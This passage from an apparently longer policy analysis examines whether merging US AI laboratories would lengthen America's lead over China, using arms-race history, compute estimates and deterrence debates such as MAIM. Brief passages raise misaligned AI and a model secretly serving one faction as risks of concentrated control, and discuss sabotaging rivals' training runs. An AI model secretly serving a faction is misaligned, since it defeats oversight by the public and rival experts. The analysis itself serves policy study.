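| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 1957 | 1968 | 1967 |
| ICBM | 1959 | 1960 | 1968 | 1985 | 1971 |

The Soviet Union was four years behind the United States on the first technology and about one year behind on the other two. A year is roughly the minimum lead a careful AI program would need, and the United States did not use either of its one-year leads to slow down. It led every other country by at least five years each time, but that did not reduce the pressure from its one close rival.

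The lags depend on what counts as having the technology. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* puts the first Soviet thermonuclear test nine months after the American one. But that device got most of its power from fission, and the Soviets did not test what Ord calls a true fusion bomb until 1955, which would make the lag about three years. For missiles, even the order could change, because the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in 1957, before the United States had a successful test. Britain bought its missiles from the United States. The table can't establish a typical lead because it covers only three technologies, and the same two countries were in front each time.

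### Followers in the disk-drive industry

In *An empirical exploration of a technology race*, Lerner (1997) studied a commercial race among makers of computer disk drives. The firms competed to store more data in the same space, which made it unusually easy to see who was ahead. Lerner found that firms that trailed the leader innovated more, even after allowing for differences in technological opportunity, access to finance and the turnover of firms in the industry.

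The economist Jennifer Reinganum had predicted this pattern. A leader that brings out a better drive mostly replaces its own sales, while a follower that does so can take the leader's customers. Lerner's finding partly supports the hope that a leader can relax, since the leaders did innovate less, but it also suggests that followers would use the opportunity to catch up. The finding fits poorly with patent-race models in which a follower that falls behind gives up, though those models may describe firms that are very far behind.

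The pattern may apply less well to a government program. Lerner found a weaker effect among firms that made drives for their own use, and a program that kept its best models for government work would resemble them. The effect was also weaker when many new firms were entering the industry, as they are in AI.

### Where the comparisons break down

Ord compares the development of the atomic bomb to "another traveller's journey in a nearby land" and warns against treating it as a map for AI. Governments built the bomb as a weapon in the middle of a total war, whereas companies are developing AI as a general technology in peacetime, so the same arms race may not occur.

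The war gave the Manhattan Project a deadline, since a bomb finished after Japan's surrender would have looked like a waste of $2 billion. An AI program would have no such deadline unless its leaders set one, which they might do by promising a result before an election or a budget vote.

Governments could also track the bomb's raw materials, but their estimates based on uranium were still wrong. AI chips are the nearest equivalent, and an estimate of China's progress based on its chips could be wrong in the same way. Model weights and algorithms are even harder to track, because they can cross a border without being physically shipped.

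The Manhattan Project had no customers or startup competitors, so its history is most relevant to a program's rivalry with a foreign state and has little bearing on its rivalry with domestic companies left outside. Disk-drive makers did face commercial competition, but a firm that rushed risked only a bad product, so Lerner's results cannot show whether a leader would use its lead to improve safety.

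## What merging the laboratories does to the lead

Pooled computing power is the main reason to expect a merger to widen the American lead. But a merged program would lose some of the speed it gained, and China might respond by merging its own laboratories. The program could then have a shorter lead than the top laboratory had before the merger.

### How much computing power a merger would pool

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power that five large American laboratories used in December 2025. The unit is one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, and newer chips count as more than one. The shares in the table assume that 16 million H100 equivalents were operating worldwide, a rough figure from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

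| Laboratory | H100 equivalents | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

These figures are a year old, and the laboratories have been growing fast. SpaceX has also begun renting some of its chips to Anthropic and Google.

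The five laboratories together used less than 40% of the world's AI computing power. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, and their share had been falling. That estimate, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Chinese-owned chips were equivalent to about a million H100s, roughly what Meta's laboratory used. If the merger excluded Meta, one American rival would therefore have about as much computing power as all the chips Chinese companies are known to own.

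Suppose, as Gan does, that research speed grows with the square root of computing power. A merger of three equal laboratories would have three times the computing power of any one of them and work $\sqrt{3}\approx 1.7$ times as fast. On Epoch AI's figures, a merger of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would be 1.6 times as fast as OpenAI alone. Adding Meta and SpaceXAI would raise this to 1.9.

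Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated that consolidation would give the largest American project four to five times as much computing power. They thought this would bring larger training runs forward by about a year. They calculated that if spending also rose to the scale of the Apollo program, the United States could train a model with 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4 by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of trend. They also warned that each increase in scale needs experiments and trial runs, which take time however many chips a project has.

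Outsiders would copy some of the leader's faster progress, so a year of it would add less than a year to the lead. The follower in the earlier example is 12 points and six months behind, and gets most of its progress from the leader's work. If the leader's speed rose 1.7-fold, from 2 points a month to about 3.5, the simple version of Gan's model gives a gap of about 21 points after a year. The follower's catch-up time would rise from 12 months to between 15 and 16.

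So the gap would grow by almost three quarters, but the time needed to close it would grow by less than a third. Even that increase may be too high, because the laboratories already learn from each other. American progress is probably faster now than any one of them could manage alone, so a merger would add less to it than estimated.

### What the program would lose

In their note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to be more bureaucratic and less innovative than several competing ones. Nobody has measured either effect. In the example with three equal laboratories, losing 42% of the pooled research speed would leave the merged program no faster than one of the original laboratories.

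Merging the laboratories would also reduce the number of independent ideas, which could be the more serious loss. When three laboratories disagree about which method to try, each can try its own, and the two that were wrong can copy the one that was right. If a merged program's managers rejected a method that later proved important, an outside developer might be the first to discover its value.

Some researchers would also leave. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that isolated computers and close surveillance could deter talented people from joining a government project. Others might object to the work becoming military, or want shares in a company. Investors who could no longer put money into OpenAI or Anthropic would look elsewhere, and OpenAI alone had committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026.

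New startups could rent chips, because the top laboratories use less than half of the world's supply. Suppose former employees of the merged laboratories founded a company and rented 5% of that supply, or 800,000 H100s, which is more than SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025. At equal ability, the startup would do research at about 42% of the speed of a program that had merged OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The government could claim the startup's chips if they were in the United States, but it would have more trouble if the startup moved to another country.

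### How China might respond

A Chinese merger could cancel the whole gain. The table uses the same example and gives the follower's catch-up time a year after the American merger. In the Chinese merger, three equal Chinese laboratories combine, which makes the follower's own research 1.7 times as fast.

| American program | China does not merge | China merges too |
|---|---|---|
| No merger | 12.0 months | not calculated |
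| Merger with no losses | 15.5 months | 11.5 months |
| Merger that loses a quarter of its speed | 13.7 months | 9.7 months |

If both countries merged their laboratories and the American program lost a quarter of its speed to bureaucracy, the US lead would be over two months shorter than if the United States had never merged its own. The exact figures depend on the example, but any successful Chinese merger would increase China's own research speed, which matters most during a pause.

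China has fewer chips to pool, and it may fall further behind in making them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei's output of AI computing power could be only about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. But Beijing could order companies to combine the chips they already have, and Hadshar and Davidson think it might do this faster than Washington would.

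It is less clear whether China would want to. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) describes AGI as a rising priority in Beijing, though less central there than in Silicon Valley. Mateusz, who studied the question at Convergence Analysis, where Katzke also works, warns that an American project could start the race it was meant to win.

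American reactions to a similar Chinese announcement give some idea of what to expect. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised the president after intelligence agencies reported that China was starting a $200 billion program to build AGI within 12 months. Participants often recommended more investment, looser energy rules and access to government data for American laboratories. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Chinese officials might divide in the same way.

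Katzke and Futerman think restraint is better for both the US and China. In their illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11% likely to do the same. But if racing alone were worth 9, that likelihood would have to exceed 50%. A merger would probably make Beijing think American restraint less likely, whatever Washington said about using the program for safety.

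China could also try to slow the program down. Hadshar and Davidson mention a blockade of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Astral Codex Ten describes a related argument that a very large American lead would prompt China to make domestic chip production its first national priority, up from about fifth. The blogger finds this argument too clever, since it would have the United States keep its lead small now to have a larger one later. That objection is fair when the question is whether to sell China chips, but it is less persuasive about a merger, which would show American intentions much more visibly.

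### What supporters expect from a merger

Many supporters of a merger care more about security than speed. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. In "IV. The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected the discovery of such spying to help persuade Washington to start a government program. If China can already steal the best models, better security would be worth more than any amount of pooled computing power.

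A single program would have more money for security, better access to government expertise, and fewer separate systems for an attacker to break into. But Forethought lists reasons why theft might not become less likely. A large program has more staff and buildings to protect, and China would try harder and perhaps sooner to steal from it. Without a merger, the government could still protect several companies or require them to protect themselves. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger would do more to keep models from less capable thieves than from China. If so, better security would lengthen the lead over most outsiders but add little to the lead over the strongest one.

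Supporters also expect a merger to end duplicated work, but this would not add to the 1.7-fold increase in speed. That figure already assumes that the merged program uses all its computing power as efficiently as one laboratory would, which it would do by ending duplication. Ending duplication could free a lot of computing power, because separate laboratories surely repeat many of each other's experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments, and other laboratories seem to do the same.

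The best argument for a merger may be that the head of the merged program could halt all its work on the same day. At present, a laboratory that stops cannot make the others stop, and Gan found that when one of three laboratories slows down alone, it achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would.

That person could also refuse to pause. A president who had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it politically hard to announce a pause, even with a longer lead. Competition also has some safety benefits, since rival companies examine each other's models and publish safety research to look responsible. The government could also impose a pause on separate companies by law. Hadshar and Davidson think such regulation is feasible, but they say one of the main ways they could be wrong is that it might fail. The case for a merger is strongest if Congress could create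 a program but could not pass or enforce a common rule.

### When a lead becomes too long

A program that could pause for years without losing its lead would also have years in which nobody else could match its AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI able to defeat other countries' armed forces would give the few people who controlled it a similar advantage over everyone else in the United States. That advantage would make a coup much more likely to succeed.

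A merger removes some of the present obstacles to this. Companies now risk losing customers to a competitor if they keep their best models to themselves. Without competitors, a merged program could offer the public a much weaker model than its best. Rival laboratories also have experts who might notice if a model secretly served one person or faction. A merger would leave fewer such outsiders, and the merged program would work more closely with the president. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly for these reasons. They also put the risk from misaligned AI below 10%, much lower than the estimates behind *AI 2040*. Someone who thought that risk much higher might accept more concentrated power to reduce it.

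The risk that the leading program will dominate its rivals grows during takeoff even if its lead in months stays the same, so no fixed number of months makes a lead too long. Late in takeoff, a month might bring as much progress as decades would at today's pace. A two-month lead could then give a program more power over its rivals than a two-year lead would today.

Some researchers doubt that any lead would bring control over other countries. CNAS stresses that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, which might be difficult or too expensive. Mateusz points out that the United States failed to get its way in Vietnam and Afghanistan, though it was far more powerful than its opponents. On this view, a long lead might leave the United States much stronger than China but still unable to dictate to it. Beijing would have to decide how to respond before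 it knew whether the United States could do so.

### Ways to limit the lead

Forethought suggests requiring a leading AGI project to sell other projects the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best model. Effective computing power accounts for both the amount of computation and the efficiency of the algorithms.

At recent rates, this rule would limit the lead to slightly less than a year. The computation in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, and the 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress implies a further 2.8-fold gain. Together they multiply effective computing power 11 to 14 times a year, so a tenfold increase takes 10 or 11 months:

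$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln(4.5\times 2.8)}\approx 0.9\ \text{years}$$

The limit would tighten as progress sped up. *AI 2040* supposes that AI software research runs at five times its present speed when AI first automates all coding. At that speed, a tenfold increase would take only about four months. The rule would therefore limit the program's power most when that power was most dangerous, but it would also leave less time for a pause when the program needed one.

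Hadshar and Davidson proposed the rule for one leading company among several. A merged program's buyers would be startups with less money for security, and China would need to steal the weights from only one of them. Selling cheap access to a slightly weaker model would avoid this risk, although customers could still distill from it. Hadshar and Davidson also suggest letting the central program only train and test models, while private companies adapt and sell them. But they doubt that such limits would hold, because a program with no competitors could abandon them whenever its leaders changed their minds.

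The international agreement in *AI 2040* would open up AI research and let companies in several countries catch up, so no project would have an overwhelming lead. To discourage cheating, each side could disable or destroy the other's new data centers if the agreement collapsed. For example, the United States might build some of its data centers in Mongolia, and China might build some of its own in Canada. This approach would deal with concentrated power more thoroughly than a sales rule, but it requires an agreement. If the United States opened up its research without one, it would lose the lead it needed for a pause.

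### The threat of sabotage

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that no great power would let a rival gain permanent superiority through AI. They called the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes it as a version of nuclear deterrence in which rivals answer any aggressive attempt at dominance with sabotage, which could range from secretly spoiling a training run to physically attacking a data center.

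Katzke and Futerman take the argument further. If superintelligence would let its owner defeat a nuclear-armed country, they see only three reasons why China might not attack an American project:

- China does not realize what superintelligence could do. But then the United States would have had little reason to race it.
- The United States hides its progress. Katzke and Futerman think this unlikely, because a project this large uses conspicuous amounts of electricity, equipment and staff.
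- China believes it has a good chance of winning. For that, the race has to be so close that the United States has no time to spare for safety.

If China can steal American models, it can keep up without attacking, and the United States has no real lead. Security that made theft impossible would make the lead real, but it would also give China more reason to use force. If Katzke and Futerman are right, any lead long enough for a careful pause is also long enough to provoke an attack.

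The most practical objection to MAIM is that sabotage might not work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. A merger could weaken this objection by concentrating the work in fewer places. Berg and Ho based their power estimates on a single site that would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. But a program that left its chips in the laboratories' existing data centers would be harder to disable.

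China would also have to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals cannot reliably see each other's progress, partly because chips and data centers are poor guides to how close a country is to superintelligence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that force can prevent dangerous AI only if there is some level of progress that a rival can both detect and stop in time. Without one, China might attack too late or attack a program that posed no immediate threat.

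Others question whether superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives the example of an attack that disables most of a country's nuclear weapons but leaves dozens of warheads for retaliation. Militaries can also disconnect their nuclear command systems from outside networks. A country that trusted its deterrent could tolerate a rival's lead. But Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of losing the deterrent could make a government quicker to attack in a crisis.

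*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defense of MAIM in AI Frontiers, argues that superintelligence would tempt rivals to attack whether or not anyone adopted the doctrine. This is a good answer to critics who think rejecting MAIM would remove the danger. The objections to MAIM are strong reasons not to rely on sabotage to keep the peace, but they do not show that a frightened government would do nothing. A cyberattack that ruined one training run could delay the program by months without any strike on American territory.

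War seems unlikely. Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and judged the probability low in absolute terms. They thought a country would be more likely to go to war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A long lead could therefore tempt the United States, as well as China, to attack. CNAS already recommends that American officials hold an exercise on when and how to stop China from developing AGI.

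### Between too short and too long

The program has to finish its safety work before outsiders catch up, so the minimum lead depends on catch-up time. The reactions of rivals and the danger to democracy set a maximum, which depends more on the capability gap because that gap determines what the program could do to everyone else.

Pooling computing power is an inefficient way to lengthen catch-up time while limiting the gap. In the example, the merger added only three or four months of catch-up time but widened the gap by almost 75%. Stopping outsiders from copying the program's work would lengthen catch-up time while widening the gap less. Chip controls would do the same by slowing the outsiders' own research, although Beijing might see either measure as hostile.

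The program could also make a large gap less threatening by pausing openly and letting Chinese inspectors confirm the pause. Beijing would then see the gap shrinking and have less reason to attack. In the earlier example of a 12-point gap, less than a third would remain after six months. A secret pause would give the program the same time for safety work but would not reassure Beijing. The dangerous period would be before the pause, when China could see the gap growing and had only an American promise that the program would stop.

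The United States could reduce its need for a long lead by becoming better able to withstand an attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) blame much of the danger on the belief that whoever builds AGI first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose making the country's AI industry more resilient to attack. If American officials thought the country could survive a few months in second place, they would have less reason to rush or to demand a lead that frightened China.

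These measures may not be enough. In the earlier example, a program that wanted to pause for a year, and have time to notice a rival's progress and restart, needed a real gap of 19 points. If Beijing would turn to sabotage once it was 15 points behind, the program could not safely build that lead. It would have to reach an agreement with China while the gap was below 15 points, or settle for a shorter pause.
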